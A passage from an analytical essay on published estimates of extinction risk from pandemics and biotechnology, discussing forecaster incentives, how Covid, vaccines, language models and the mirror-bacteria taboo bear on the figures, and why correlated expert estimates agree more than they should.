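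Forecasters also have little incentive to answer the extinction question carefully. One joked that the best strategy is to enter the lowest possible probability, because nobody will be around to collect points if humanity dies out. Another reader of *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* replied that this incentive is tiny, giving Metaculus a 6 percent chance of still existing in 2100 and a given user a 1 percent chance of still being alive. That answers the joke well, but it also means that hardly anyone expects a reward for accuracy.

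### What the events since 2020 explain

The largest real change of mind was the tenfold drop in the superforecasters' estimate during the 2022 tournament. None of the obvious events can explain it. By then Covid-19 was more than two years old, the vaccines had been in use for well over a year, and ChatGPT hadn't come out yet.

Covid-19 should have had only a modest effect on these estimates. Ord says it may have killed more than 25 million people, about 0.3 percent of humanity. Such a disease provides evidence about how governments behave in a pandemic, but very little about whether someone could make a pathogen that kills everyone. In 2020, the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *The Precipice* expressed hope that Covid would be a "warning shot" that left people better prepared. Ord was disappointed by the response, so for him, at least, Covid was a reason to raise the estimate.

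Faster vaccines are a reason to lower the estimated risk. Several Covid vaccines were ready within a year, sooner than experts had expected. If this halved the chance that medicine comes too late, the total risk in Fodor's chain would also halve, from one in 500,000 to one in a million. Ord's one in 30 would become one in 60 if every catastrophe he had in mind depended on a slow vaccine. That change is well within the factor of three that Ord allows for error, so he could reasonably keep his estimate. Vaccines would also help less against a disease that spreads unnoticed for years.

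The evidence on language models is harder to interpret. Between June 2022 and September 2023, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT, the weighted Metaculus forecast for an AI catastrophe doubled and the one for biotechnology fell by about a third. If forecasters had thought chatbots would greatly help people make pathogens, the biotechnology forecast would probably have risen. Perhaps they weren't worried about this, or perhaps they were and counted those pandemics as AI failures, which the questions' wording doesn't clearly rule out.

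Later forecasts of ordinary epidemics don't show a rise either, even though the same forecasters expected certain AI abilities to multiply the risk. Their median fell slightly after the disappointing laboratory trial. For existential risk, no one seems to have published a before-and-after estimate that isolates the effect of language models. I think people disagree about whether AI's help matters, and most of the published existential figures are too old or too vague to show it.

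Protective technology has changed at most one of these figures. Most of its benefit is still to come, and estimates covering the coming decades may already include it. The development most clearly linked to a revised figure is the taboo on making mirror bacteria, which is a change in scientists' behavior rather than a technology. Snyder-Beattie credits the taboo with a two- to fourfold reduction in risk, although his before-and-after figures imply a four- to eightfold one.

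Some of these changes also cancel out. If faster vaccines halved the risk and language models doubled it, an author could reasonably keep the same estimate. From the estimate alone, readers couldn't tell that author from one who hadn't thought about the subject since 2020.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

The Oxford survey gave 2 percent in 2008, Ord gave 3.3 percent in 2020 and Snyder-Beattie gave 1 to 3 percent in 2025. Aird warns that people who make these estimates have often seen one another's numbers, so the agreement is weaker evidence that the risk is a few percent than it would be if the figures had been reached independently.

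Several of the sources are linked. Both of the other early sources drew on the Oxford survey, and the description of the Metaculus extinction question quotes the survey's 19 percent total for all causes. Ord and Snyder-Beattie have written a paper together. The 80,000 Hours range for 2026 comes from the tournament, so averaging the table's rows counts the tournament twice.

There is a simple formula for how much this matters. If n people make estimates whose errors have a correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, their average is only as reliable as the average of this many independent estimates:

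effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With ten people and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8. Adding more people hardly helps, because the effective number can't exceed 1 ÷ r, or two in this case. The correlation for existential risk estimates is unknown, but 0.5 seems plausible for people who have worked in the same institute and read the same books.

People who choose this field tend to be worried already, so their estimates would be similar even if they had never read one another. Sceptics have the same problem on a smaller scale. Fodor wrote his estimate as a reply to Ord, and the superforecasters reached their final median after months of discussion.

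Snyder-Beattie's agreement is still some evidence even though he had seen Ord's estimate, because his growing doubts about direct extinction suggest that he was willing to disagree. It is much weaker evidence than a similar number from someone who had never seen Ord's. A survey of biologists who hadn't seen any of these figures would be better, but nobody appears to have run one on extinction.
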